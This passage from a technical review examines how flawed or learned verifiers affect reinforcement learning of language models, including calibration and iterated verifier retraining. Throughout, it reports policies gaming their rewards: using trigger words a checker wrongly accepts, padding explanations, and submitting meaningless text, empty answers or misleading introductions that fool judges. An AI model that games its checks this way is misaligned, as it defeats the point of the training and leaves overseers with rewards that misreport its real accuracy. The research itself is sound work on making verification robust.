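Before training, the models were right on 20.6% and 16.2% of attempts. With the polite word as the trigger, both models therefore improved but ended far below what clean training achieved, which Egashira and colleagues call a plateau. With the programming language as the trigger, the models lost most of the ability they already had.

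The plateau occurred because the checker's false-positive rate reached nearly 1 by about step 50 where it accepted approximate answers. From then on, it accepted both correct and incorrect solutions almost every time, so J was close to zero. Since almost every solution to a problem earned the same reward, none stood out from the average and the policy had nothing left to learn from.

The collapse is harder to explain this way. The checker with the programming-language flaw never rejected a correct answer, so m was 0 and J equalled 1 − f, which cannot be negative. The policies collapsed because training reinforced the trigger together with the rest of the solution. Solutions with the polite word otherwise contained mostly sound arithmetic, but solutions that named the programming language contained code, followed by a made-up number presented as the code's output. Policies that learned to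 write the second kind stopped doing the arithmetic.

Egashira and colleagues use a trigger's *conditional advantage* to measure whether it goes along with good solutions. They take the true reward of each solution containing the trigger, subtract the mean true reward for that problem, divide by the standard deviation of the problem's true rewards, and average the results. If one of four solutions to a problem is correct, it gets 1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. A trigger then has a conditional advantage of 0.58 if it appears in the correct solution and one wrong one, and −0.58 if it appears only in wrong ones.

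They then chose 51 three-word phrases from the models' ordinary output and trained a separate model with each phrase as the trigger. Four of the phrases show the pattern:

| Kind of phrase | Share of solutions at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats part of the instructions | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| Describes an addition | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| Introduces the first addition | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
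| Announces a check | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Common phrases associated with poor solutions tended to cause collapse, while those associated with good solutions tended to cause a plateau. The phrase that announces a check was rarer and associated with poor solutions. Early training made it even rarer, and the policy learned to add correctly without ever exploiting it.

An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote the name of the programming language during training, so the flaw triggered by that name had no effect on it. When the trigger worked only half the time, the base models did not exploit it either, and they learned almost as well as with a clean checker. When it worked 80% of the time, it badly delayed training but no longer caused complete collapse.

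These results make it hard to judge before training how harmful a flaw will be. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of approximate answers that the checker accepted, keeping only those on one side of the correct answer. The new checker made strictly fewer mistakes but produced worse policies, probably because it pushed them to consistently overestimate or underestimate. The effect of a flaw also depends on the starting policy. Accepting approximate answers made the base models plateau, but it made the instruction-tuned model collapse at every tolerance except the strictest.

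False negatives had a different effect, because a policy can learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive words that confused the language detector. Both models then improved at arithmetic, after a delay.

Switching regularly to a trusted check can limit the damage. Replacing the flawed checker with the correct one on every tenth step eliminated most of the plateaus but only slightly slowed the collapse. Replacing it on every second step stopped the collapse, though the policies usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. Because the flawed checker accepted everything they wrote, all the useful learning came from the steps that used the correct one. Such checks are easy when problems have answer keys, but checking half of all training steps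 may be impractical if experts must grade the solutions.

The same three outcomes appeared with a 32-billion-parameter model, with other training algorithms and across three random seeds. But the task was simple and the researchers chose the verifier's errors, so the experiments show what each kind of error can do but not how common it is in real verifiers.

### How an exploit spreads from one problem to another

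In the worked example, exploits took over because they scored 0.99 and good rollouts scored 0.9. A verifier that only accepts or rejects would give both a reward of 1. Reweighting would then multiply both by the same factor, so there would still be one exploit for every 600 good rollouts, however strong the optimisation. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) describes this as a filter that removes rejected solutions but leaves the mix of accepted ones unchanged.

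Real training differs from the filter in two ways. First, when two solutions to a problem earn equal reward, gradient updates favour the one that is already more common. Second, a language model uses the same weights for every problem, so what it learns on one affects its behaviour on the others.

Li and colleagues isolated the second effect with a model small enough that they could calculate the probability of every answer exactly. It had about 100,000 parameters and solved 64 single-digit multiplication problems, each with 100 possible answers. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one particular wrong answer. In one version, each problem had its own wrong answer, and in another, all 64 had the same one. The false-positive rate, as usually counted, was identical in both versions.

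A simplified calculation shows why sharing matters. Suppose the verifier accepts a certain wrong answer on a fraction u of problems, the policy writes it equally often on all of them, and the policy's average reward is V. Each time the answer is accepted, it earns 1 − V more than the average. Each time it is rejected, it earns V less. The net push on it is

u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V.

An answer that works on 30% of problems gets a push of +0.1 when the average reward is 0.2 and −0.5 when it reaches 0.8, so training first makes the answer more common and then less common. An answer that works on every problem gets a positive push until the policy earns full reward. The full formula weights u, the share of problems on which an answer works, by how often the policy writes the answer on each problem and by how strongly learning on one problem affects another.

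The experiments fit this account. Before training, wrong answers made up 12.8% of what the verifier accepted. When every problem had its own wrong answer, training cut this share to 2.5%, and the policy reached 97% accuracy. When all problems had the same wrong answer, the share after training was 16% and accuracy was 84%. The rise to 16% is within the margin of error, but with a learning rate three times as high, the share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, so that nothing learned on one problem could affect another, the difference between shared and separate wrong answers almost disappeared.

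This changes which flaws are most worth fixing. Li and colleagues built a verifier that accepted one wrong answer on every problem and other wrong answers on only a single problem each. They compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors, one fixing the shared flaw and the other fixing the single-problem flaws. Fixing the shared flaw led to accuracy that was 8 percentage points higher than the other repair at the standard learning rate, and 38 points higher at the higher learning rate. The policy's reward was above 0.97 in every case, so a developer watching only the reward would not have noticed the difference in accuracy.

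A KL penalty can also reduce accuracy here, because it pulls the policy back towards the starting mix of accepted answers. This stops training from suppressing flaws that work on only a few problems. With separate wrong answers, a strong penalty lowered accuracy from 98% to 82%.

This account would explain why the triggers of Egashira and colleagues were so damaging, since the same word earns a reward on every sum. However, nobody has yet measured these quantities in a full-sized language model, and in the small model the direction of the effect sometimes depended on the learning rate.

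### Auditing a verifier before training

If the kind of error matters more than the error rate, developers need a test that tells the kinds apart. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task for this purpose. A set of access rules allows or blocks each request based on features such as the tool requested and the user's role. A 4-billion-parameter policy must explain each decision by naming the features that caused it. Only 124,416 requests are possible, so a program can check them all to find the smallest sets of features that guarantee a decision. The true reward is high if an explanation names the features that mattered and no others.

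Arunkumar and colleagues then made seven kinds of imperfect verifier and trained a policy against each, while the exact program scored every rollout in the background. Before training, they audited each verifier on explanations whose quality they knew. The main measure, *selection error*, is the chance that the verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half, so random guessing would give 0.5. They also recorded whether each verifier was optimistic, meaning it scored explanations above their true reward on average.

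| Verifier | Selection error | True reward after training (two numbers for two runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only the allow-or-block decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Checks only that the named features are sufficient | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Ignores irrelevant features in the explanation | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
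| Can't tell related features apart | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Lacks one of the access rules | 0.023 to 0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | 0.090 | 0.865 |

The clearest exploit involved the verifier that checks only for sufficiency. A long enough list of features is always sufficient, so the policy learned to pad its explanations, in one case naming eight features when three would have been enough. On held-out cases, this verifier's reward reached 0.940 while the true reward fell from the starting policy's 0.731 to 0.667. Policies also padded their explanations when the verifier ignored irrelevant features.

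The verifier that checks only the decision failed in another way, because the policy almost always got the decision right. In 137 of the 150 training steps, all the rollouts earned the same reward, so the policy learned nothing. Random misreading weakened the signal but gave the policy nothing to exploit. The last three verifiers in the table often gave the wrong score, but they mostly ranked explanations correctly and did little harm.

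Across these runs, the loss of true reward was roughly proportional to selection error multiplied by the share of training steps on which rewards differed. When that product was the same, optimistic verifiers caused about 2.3 times as much loss of true reward as pessimistic ones. A pessimistic verifier withholds rewards from good explanations, while an optimistic one can reward a bad habit that the policy can learn.

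Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with new code, a second model and several other changes. The four patterns (padding, lack of signal, weakened signal and little harm) appeared again, and optimistic verifiers were again worse than pessimistic ones. The size of the damage did not replicate. The sufficiency verifier had reduced the policy's true reward by about 0.22 in the original experiment, but the reduction was between 0.02 and 0.10 in the ten repeat runs, and in three of them it was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the explanations the researchers tested, such as the number of trainable weights and their numerical precision, accounted for the difference. The audit may therefore help developers choose between verifiers, but they can't use it to predict how much accuracy they will lose.

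The audit could detect that the sufficiency verifier overrates padding because its test explanations included padded ones. An audit of a learned verifier would miss any exploit that its designers had not thought to test for.

### Learned verifiers in mathematics

Real learned verifiers have flaws that nobody introduced deliberately. Huang and colleagues had a hybrid verifier that combined a rule-based checker with a language model, and they tried to improve it by fine-tuning the language model to judge answers. On a fixed test of answers that the rules had rejected, the fine-tuned verifier recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct.

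The verifier did worse as a reward. After about 450 training steps, the policy's reward rose sharply. Huang and colleagues had a stronger model, GPT-4o, grade a sample of answers at each checkpoint, and its grades diverged from the reward at the same point and later fell steeply. The policy had learned to exploit the verifier, which accepted some answers consisting of a single symbol or a long stretch of meaningless text, even though it was given the correct answer. The best checkpoint from this run reached 55.6%, barely above the 55.0% from the rules alone.

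When they repeated the training with a discriminative verifier, which writes no reasoning, its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grades throughout, and accuracy did not collapse. In a separate test, Huang and colleagues tried 13 kinds of deceptive answer on many verifiers. One kind, a misleading introduction, fooled the fine-tuned generative verifier 35% of the time and the discriminative one 0.2% of the time. They suggest that deceptive text can steer the reasoning a generative verifier writes before its verdict. But the two verifiers also differed in size and training data, so the comparison does not prove that the output format caused the gap. Cobbe and colleagues' verifier output only a number, and accuracy still fell when it selected among too many solutions.

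The generative model was vulnerable before fine-tuning too. Misleading introductions fooled it about 22% of the time, but the policy trained against it never exploited this weakness. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find it. If so, a stronger policy may exploit a verifier that a weaker one did not.

High accuracy on a fixed sample is therefore limited evidence of safety. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for AI agents that use simulated phone apps. Its verifier combines exact checks with a language model that grades free text. On 450 hand-labelled runs, 99% of the runs that this verifier accepted were correct, compared with 53% for a language model working alone. The researchers still added checks against reward hacking to the text grader.

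Process reward models, which score individual steps, have also failed when developers used them as the whole reward. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 71% to 31% as its reward rose. In another study they describe, 43% of a policy's gain in reward disappeared when the researchers rephrased its solutions, which suggests that the reward model was rewarding style as well as logic. One process reward model withstood deliberate attacks before training, but a policy still exploited it during training. The fall in accuracy did not occur when the developers used the process reward model only on problems where every rollout had failed. The final-answer check then decided the reward whenever some solutions passed and others failed.

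Whether a policy learns to exploit an error also depends partly on chance. Gupta and Joshi report that when a language-model judge supplied the reward on competition problems, 5 of 10 otherwise identical runs collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to submit empty answers. Fine-tuning the judge on known exploits prevented these collapses, but the judge was still vulnerable to new exploits.

### Is a noisy verifier good enough?

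The title of Plesner and colleagues' paper suggests that an imperfect verifier is good enough for training, while Egashira and colleagues' results suggest that training with one can be disastrous. The type of error explains most of this disagreement. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time the policy saw a problem, so the policy had no consistent error to learn. They state that their results do not establish robustness to persistent biases.

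Their own paper contains an example of the difference. When they replaced the unit tests with a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 0.871, close to the 0.900 from clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.704, and it then fell to 0.652 while the judge's reward kept rising. Inverting 30% of batches at random had lowered the score by only about 2 points. The researchers did only one run with each judge and did not identify what the policy was exploiting, but over-optimisation would produce this pattern.

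Some errors fall between random errors and exploits because they are consistent but the policy can't easily turn them into a general habit. Weak test suites for code are an example, because each one misses different bugs. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that training did not increase the share of wrongly accepted programs in any of three model families. The theory predicts this for J above zero, but the errors were not harmless. In one run, close to half of the reward that the weak tests wrongly gave went to programs with real bugs. Li and colleagues suggest that such flaws spread less because each works on only one problem, though they have not tested this on these models. Incorrect answer keys can also do lasting damage. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, wrong keys taken from a model's own mistakes lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points when they made up 10% of the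 keys and by 9.8 points when they made up all of them.

The type of error does not explain every disagreement. Gupta and Joshi describe one set of experiments in which purely random errors reduced performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those runs had a fixed length and a KL penalty but no clipping, a common limit on the size of each update. In a short follow-up, restoring clipping recovered about 6 points. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 training studies in their survey used a Qwen model. A learned verifier is likely to make both random and consistent errors, and its average error rate does not show how many of the consistent ones a particular policy will find.

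## What does it mean for a verifier to stay calibrated as the policy changes?

A verifier is calibrated on a policy's rollouts if its scores match how often those rollouts are correct. Of the solutions that score 0.8, 80% are right, and the same holds at every other score:

P(correct | V = s) = s.

The probability on the left depends on which policy wrote the solutions and which problems they answer, so a verifier can be calibrated on one policy's rollouts but not on another's. To stay calibrated, it has to satisfy the equation for every policy that training produces. Its average score would then equal each policy's accuracy, so the average score could not rise while accuracy fell.

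### Calibration, ranking and soundness

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts rollouts into bins by score, takes the gap between the average score and the share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the rollouts:

ECE = Σ (share of rollouts in bin) × |average score in bin − share correct in bin|.

Suppose a verifier gives 70% of rollouts a score of about 0.9, and 80% of those are correct. It gives the other 30% a score of about 0.2, and 25% of those are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is then 0.7 × |0.9 − 0.8| + 0.3 × |0.2 − 0.25| = 0.085.

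Calibration is separate from the ability to rank solutions. Ranking is usually measured by AUC, the chance that a random correct solution scores above a random incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) point out in *Know What You Don't Know* that a verifier can get an ECE of zero by giving every solution the policy's average accuracy, but identical scores can't rank solutions. A transformation that keeps scores in the same order doesn't affect the ranking, but it can change the calibration.

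Soundness is a separate property. A verifier is sound if it rejects every incorrect solution, so soundness is defined only for a given acceptance threshold. The table shows four verifiers for a policy whose solutions are correct 60% of the time, with a threshold of 0.5.

| Scores | ECE | AUC | Sound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 for every solution | 0 | 0.5 | No |
| 0.9 for correct solutions, 0.7 for incorrect ones | 0.34 | 1 | No |
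| 0 for every solution | 0.6 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 0.9 for a group that is 90% correct, 0.1 for a group that is 10% correct | 0 | 0.89 | No |

The last verifier is calibrated and ranks well, but one in ten of the solutions it accepts is wrong. A calibrated verifier is sound only if every solution it accepts scores exactly 1.

A verifier that is good at choosing the best of several attempts may still be poorly calibrated. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared two verifiers of coding agents' work. Selecting attempts with the first verifier raised the success rate by 4.7 percentage points, and with the second by 4.5. But the first ranked solutions better, with an AUC 0.095 higher, and was better calibrated, with an ECE a third as large. Reinforcement learning improved steadily with the first and collapsed with the second. Because the verifiers differed in both ranking and calibration,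 we can't tell which difference caused the collapse. Some miscalibration should be harmless in training, since adding a constant to every score on a problem doesn't change which solutions score above the average.

### Why reweighting by score preserves calibration

There is a simple argument that a calibrated verifier should survive optimisation.

1. Take one problem, and suppose the new policy multiplies each solution's original probability by a factor that depends only on its score, then rescales. Best-of-n does this, and so does the optimal policy under a KL penalty, where the factor is exp(V/β).
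2. All solutions to that problem with a score of 0.8 get the same factor. They may become more or less common as a group, but the proportions within the group don't change.
3. If 80% of them were correct before, 80% still are. The same is true at every other score.
4. A verifier that was calibrated on this problem is therefore still calibrated on it, however strong the optimisation.

On such a problem, accuracy rises exactly as fast as the mean score. The covariance between score and correctness in the earlier rule equals the variance of the score, so the covariance can never be negative.

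In the earlier worked example, the verifier was wrong about the exploits from the start, but they were so rare that its ECE was only 0.001. At k = 100, its ECE was 0.92.

The argument therefore requires the verifier to be calibrated on each problem separately and at every score, including rare ones, and the policy to change only by reweighting. In practice, none of these conditions holds reliably.

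### Calibration that holds only on average

Developers usually measure calibration on rollouts pooled from many problems, where overestimates on one problem can cancel underestimates on another. Selection can then change the mix of rollouts so that these errors no longer cancel.

Suppose a verifier accepts 60% of a policy's solutions to an easy problem, and 98% of those are correct. It accepts 5% of the solutions to a hard problem, and only 40% of those are correct. With one rollout per problem, 92% of accepted solutions are for the easy problem, and about 6% of all accepted solutions are wrong. With best-of-32, there is an 81% chance that at least one solution to the hard problem is accepted, so 45% of accepted solutions are for that problem. If accepted solutions to each problem are as reliable as before, the overall error rate rises to 28%.

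*Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) measured how selection affects a verifier's threshold. The policies were two 4-billion-parameter language models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3-4B, solving grade-school mathematics problems. The verifiers were simple classifiers. One, called *confidence*, used the probabilities the policy gave to its own words, and another, called a *probe*, used the policy's internal activations. A statistical procedure used labelled solutions to choose each threshold so that, with 90% confidence, the error rate among accepted solutions would stay below a target. If no threshold qualified, the procedure accepted nothing. The targets were 16% for Qwen3.5-4B and 10% for Qwen3-4B, roughly the models' ordinary error rates.

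Balaji set the thresholds using ordinary rollouts on half of the problems, then applied them to best-of-n selections on the other half. He repeated this for 1,000 random splits. In a second version, he set the thresholds using labelled solutions that had also been selected by best-of-n, so they were chosen the same way as the solutions the thresholds were applied to. Coverage is the average share of solutions accepted, including splits in which the procedure accepted none.

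| Policy and verifier | Error ÷ target, old threshold, n = 1 | Same, n = 32 | Coverage after recalibration, n = 1 | Same, n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, confidence | 0.92 | 1.25 | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, probe | 0.70 | 0.69 | 8.7% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, confidence | 0.78 | 1.12 | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, probe | 0.87 | 1.52 | 2.6% | 0.0% |

With the old thresholds, three of the four pairs exceeded their error target at n = 32. Recalibration restored the guarantee, but those three pairs then accepted almost nothing. In the fourth pair, the probe on Qwen3.5-4B, selection cut the policy's error rate to 12%, well below the target, and coverage rose.

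Best-of-n can't change the chance that a solution with a given score on a given problem is correct. The extra errors must have come from solutions to harder problems clearing the threshold more often, as in the example above, or from very high scores being less reliable than moderately high ones. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. Its error figures are also rough, because the procedure found an acceptable threshold in only 3% to 14% of splits for these pairs.

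Those abstentions could also mislead a developer, because a procedure can meet its guarantee overall and still be wrong most of the times it is used. The error rate exceeded the target in at most 5.6% of all splits, within the 10% that the original guarantee allows, because most splits accepted nothing. Balaji calls this "validity by abstention".

Differences between problems also make miscalibration harder to repair. Park and colleagues tested one process reward model on the outputs of six language models. Its ECE ranged from 0.10 to 0.28 on a standard set of mathematics problems, and from 0.24 to 0.51 on harder competition problems. Standard corrections apply a single curve to all scores, which works when the verifier overestimates everything by a similar amount, but they mostly failed on the competition problems. Fine-tuning the verifier's output layer on measured success rates brought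 ECE below 0.10 for all six models on the same problems. Some of the variation between models was probably unavoidable, because this verifier scores partial solutions, and a strong model is more likely than a weak one to finish the same partial solution correctly. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) reports substantial gains from a related method when the verifier already ranked solutions reliably.

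### Too few examples at high scores

Optimisation moves a policy's rollouts towards high scores, where the starting policy provided little data. Suppose 1,000 labelled rollouts from the starting policy include ten that score about 0.97, and only five of those are correct. The gap between score and accuracy in that bin is 0.47, but it adds less than 0.005 to the expected calibration error (ECE) because the bin holds 1% of the rollouts. If training moves every rollout into that bin and half are still wrong, the ECE becomes 0.47.

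Bai and colleagues (2022) gave an early report of this problem in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They studied preference reward models, which are calibrated when the difference between two responses' scores correctly predicts how often people prefer one to the other. A model trained only on helpfulness was very well calibrated on data like its training data. But their models became less calibrated and less robust at higher scores, and they attributed this to a lack of data there.

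They also split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. When they trained a policy against one of the models, both gave it similar scores at first, but later the other model gave it lower scores than the one it was trained against. This gap probably understates the problem, because the two models may share mistakes.

To fix this, they collected new comparisons on responses from the best policies so far, mixed them with the old data and retrained. In a test with equal amounts of data, people preferred the policy trained with the mixture, which is consistent with the explanation. But the updated reward model was still less accurate on responses from the newer policies (67%) than on those from the original one (74%). Good responses may be harder to tell apart, in which case more data would fix only part of the problem.

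Shum and colleagues found a similar benefit from more training data for verifiers of correctness. A verifier trained on 500 examples had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.481, about seven times that of one trained on 100,000. With fewer than 5,000 examples, choosing among more attempts sometimes lowered the success rate, as it did with Cobbe and colleagues' verifier.

### New solutions at familiar scores

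Reinforcement learning can make one solution more likely than another with the same score. A habit that earns rewards on some problems can spread to others, regardless of how it scores there, as in Li and colleagues' experiments.

Suppose that, on one problem, 90% of the solutions scoring 0.9 are careful and correct, and 10% are confidently worded and wrong. The verifier is calibrated at this score. If confident wording earns rewards on other problems, and the confidently worded solutions become ten times as common relative to the careful ones, the ratio changes from 90:10 to 90:100. They all still score 0.9, but only 47% are correct. Training can also produce kinds of solution that the starting policy never wrote, and we can't tell from the original data how reliable their scores are.

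*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes the same difficulty for preference models, which have to score responses unlike those they were trained on. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 verifiers for robots, concludes that a correction made once stops holding after the next round of training. Standard calibration guarantees assume that later rollouts come from the same pool as the labelled ones, and training the policy changes that pool.

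*Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) provides some direct evidence from image-generating models. As the policy moved away from its starting point, a frozen verifier's rankings agreed less and less with an external panel's. The researchers then updated the verifier between rounds using its own labels. Agreement recovered briefly after each update, but its peak fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over five rounds. Rescaling the scores could not have repaired this failure of ranking. The experiment provides little evidence about retraining on problems with known answers, where the labels don't depend on the verifier.

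### When the policy's accuracy changes

A score's meaning can also change when the policy becomes more or less accurate overall. Suppose developers train a verifier on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, and it is calibrated on that mixture. A solution that scores 0.8 then has odds of 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1, of being correct. Since the mixture contains equal numbers of each, solutions that score 0.8 are four times as common among correct solutions as among incorrect ones.

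For another policy, Bayes' rule multiplies this factor by the policy's own odds of being right. If p is the policy's accuracy and s is the score,

true odds = s/(1 − s) × p/(1 − p).

| Policy's accuracy | Policy's odds | Odds after a score of 0.8 | True chance of being correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.25 × 4 = 1 | 50% |
| 50% | 1 | 1 × 4 = 4 | 80% |
| 90% | 9 | 9 × 4 = 36 | 97% |

If a share q of the training mixture was correct, rather than half, the right-hand side must also be divided by q/(1 − q). Applying the same correction to every solution to a problem doesn't change their ranking, so best-of-n picks the same solution.

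Shum and colleagues varied the mixture from two correct examples per incorrect one to eight incorrect examples per correct one, while keeping the total data fixed. On one policy's attempts, the AUC stayed between 0.778 and 0.805, but the ECE ranged from 0.080 to 0.349. On a stronger policy's attempts, the ECE reached 0.541. Bayes' rule predicts this pattern, because a verifier trained mostly on failures underrates a policy that usually succeeds, and underrates a better policy even more. But the ECE did not change steadily with the mixture, so something besides the base rate also affected it.

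The effect also appeared when Balaji applied thresholds set on grade-school mathematics to other benchmarks. The error rate among accepted solutions exceeded the target in 40 of the 45 cases where the policy's own error rate on the new task was above the target, and in none of the 27 cases where it was below.

The odds formula assumes that correct solutions still look as they did before, that incorrect ones do too, and that only their proportions have changed. Reweighting solutions by score, as best-of-n does, breaks this assumption. Suppose a verifier is calibrated on every problem and best-of-n raises the policy's accuracy from 60% to 90%. A solution that scores 0.8 still has an 80% chance of being correct, but the formula, with q = 0.6, would raise this to 96%. Reinforcement learning can involve both kinds of change as well as new kinds of solution, so developers can't correct the scores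 from the policy's new accuracy alone. They need to label some of the new rollouts and check how often solutions with each score are correct.

### Why training on pairs leaves the scores uncalibrated

Everything so far assumes that scores are meant as probabilities, but that depends on how the verifier was trained. With a squared penalty on single solutions, as in Cobbe and colleagues' method, the average penalty is lowest when each solution's score equals its chance of being correct. For example, if 80% of the solutions that look alike to the verifier are correct, the best score for them is 0.8.

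The pairwise method used by Kirchner and colleagues has no such target. If the correct solution in a pair scores a and the incorrect one scores b, the standard loss is

log(1 + exp(b − a)).

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores in a pair, so scores of 3 and 1 give the same loss as scores of −1 and −3. The logistic function, the usual way to turn such scores into probabilities, converts the first pair to 0.95 and 0.73 and the second to 0.27 and 0.05. Both solutions in a pair answer the same problem, so adding a different constant to the scores on each problem leaves the loss unchanged. A score of 2 may therefore indicate an excellent solution on one problem and a poor one on another.

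The loss also does little to determine how far apart the scores are. If the verifier orders every pair correctly, spreading the scores out always lowers the loss, which is 0.127 for a difference of 2 and 0.018 for a difference of 4. The spread then depends on details such as how long training lasts. Only wrongly ordered pairs limit it. If the verifier orders nine out of ten similar pairs correctly, the loss is lowest at a difference of log 9, or about 2.2. That difference gives the correct probability, 90%, that the higher-scored solution in a pair is the right one, but it doesn't give the chance that a single solution is correct. This is why Bai and colleagues could test the calibration of score differences while describing single scores as "not directly meaningful".

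*InfAlign* (2024) shows how much such scores can vary between prompts. It uses "calibrated" in another sense, in which a response's score should equal its rank among the policy's responses to the same prompt. It tested a reward model trained on helpfulness preferences, using 100 responses to each of 10 prompts. On most prompts the scores clearly deviated from the ranks, and the size of the deviation differed between prompts, so a single conversion from score to rank would not have corrected them all.

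### Can calibration be made to last?

Since averages hide errors, one possible remedy is to require accurate predictions within many groups at once. Researchers in algorithmic fairness developed this idea, called multicalibration, to stop predictors from being systematically wrong about minorities. *Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) showed that it also helps when the population changes.

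They use a simple version of the condition. Let X be a case, Y its outcome (0 or 1) and p(X) the prediction. For every weighting function c in a chosen class,

|E[c(X) × (Y − p(X))]| ≤ α.

If c is 1 inside a group and 0 outside it, the condition limits the predictor's total bias on that group. But c can also be how common a case is in a new population divided by how common it was in the old one. Weighting the old population by this ratio reproduces the new one, so the average prediction in the new population is within α of the true average, even though nobody has labelled any cases from it.

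For a verifier, a case is a problem and a solution, and the ratio is π(y)/π₀(y), the solution's probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the starting policy. If the chosen class contains this ratio, the verifier's average score stays within α of the trained policy's accuracy. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) extends the theory to settings where multicalibration itself carries over, at least approximately, to the new population.

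Kim and colleagues tested the idea by training predictors of 15-year mortality on one health survey of American adults and applying them to another with a different mix of people. Using the first survey's mortality rate unchanged gave an error of 10.1 percentage points. An ordinary predictor reduced the error to 1.1 points, and a multicalibrated one to 0.5. In a second test, with much larger artificial shifts, accuracy depended heavily on the choice of class. A predictor corrected with decision trees handled shifts that followed a decision tree but made considerable errors on shifts of another form.

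The theorem also requires that the same case always has the same chance of each outcome. Finished solutions meet this condition if the verifier sees the full text, because a solution is right or wrong whoever wrote it, but partial solutions don't, because their success depends on the policy that completes them. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) shows that when the chance of each outcome for a given case changes, the groups have to be defined by outcomes as well as cases, and in general no single predictor is best for every population.

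The size of the ratio is a larger obstacle. If the starting policy writes an exploit once in a billion attempts and the trained policy writes it half the time, the ratio is 500 million. No realistic set of labelled rollouts from the starting policy would contain the exploit, so developers could not check whether the condition holds for it. The surveyed populations also did not change in response to the predictor, whereas training pushes a policy towards whatever the verifier overrates. Multicalibration might keep a verifier accurate through moderate reweighting of familiar solutions, but developers need new labels to check whether it is right about unfamiliar ones.

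## What happens when a verifier is retrained against a policy that only maximises its score?

Retraining a verifier on solutions that fooled it usually makes the next policy take longer to fool it again. With some verifiers, the next policy fails to do so within a long training run. The main evidence is "iterative Goodharting", an experiment that Kirchner and colleagues published in July 2024. In each round, a policy trains on the verifier's score alone until most of its solutions are wrong. The verifier then trains on labelled examples of those solutions.

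Kirchner and colleagues tested this set-up less thoroughly than their main method, in which the policy plays both a helpful role and a deliberately misleading one.

### The procedure

The policies and verifiers were language models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, with a little extra training on mathematical text. The verifiers came in several sizes, and their pretraining computation ranged from one ten-thousandth of the policy's for the smallest to the same amount for the largest.

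Kirchner and colleagues used problems from GSM8K and added 100,000 similar ones generated by ChatGPT, so that a shortage of data would not limit training. Some of the generated answers may be wrong, but verifiers trained on generated problems did about as well on test problems as verifiers trained on real ones. The researchers randomly split all the problems in half, with one half for the policy and the other for the verifier.

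1. Sample solutions from the starting policy to the problems in the verifier's half, and label each one by comparing its final answer with the key.
2. Train the verifier, from its original weights, on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.
3. Train the policy, from its original weights, to maximise the verifier's score on the problems in the policy's half, with a small KL penalty. Stop when its accuracy over the last 80 steps averages less than 20%, or after 8,000 steps.
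4. Go back to the versions of the policy saved throughout this run (its checkpoints), sample their solutions to the problems in the verifier's half, and label them.
5. Mix equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from step 4 into the verifier's data. Remove some older solutions, so that the number per problem stays the same.
6. Return to step 2.

The answer key decides when the policy's training stops, but it never affects the policy's reward.

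The verifier's loss has two parts. For a correct solution z₁ and an incorrect solution z₂ to the same problem x, it is

−log σ(V(x, z₁) − V(x, z₂)) + λ × (average of V(x, z)²),

where σ is the logistic function and λ is a small constant. (The formula printed in the paper lacks the first minus sign, without which the verifier would learn to prefer incorrect solutions.) The first part is the pairwise loss described earlier, and the second pulls scores towards zero. Scores of 3 and 1 have the same pairwise loss as scores of 1 and −1, but their average square is 5 rather than 1, so training prefers the second pair.

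This centring term removes the arbitrary constant that pairwise training would otherwise leave in each problem's scores. The experiment shows how long a policy could be trained on the verifier's score before it began to exploit the verifier's errors. It can't show whether the verifier stayed calibrated, because the scores are still not probabilities.

### What each choice is for

Training the policy until it collapses is a way to collect exploits that the verifier overrates and that training can reach. A researcher inventing wrong solutions by hand could not guarantee either property. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the research, explains that in the version with roles, an exploit is meant to stop being convincing once the verifier has trained on it, so the next policy has to look for another.

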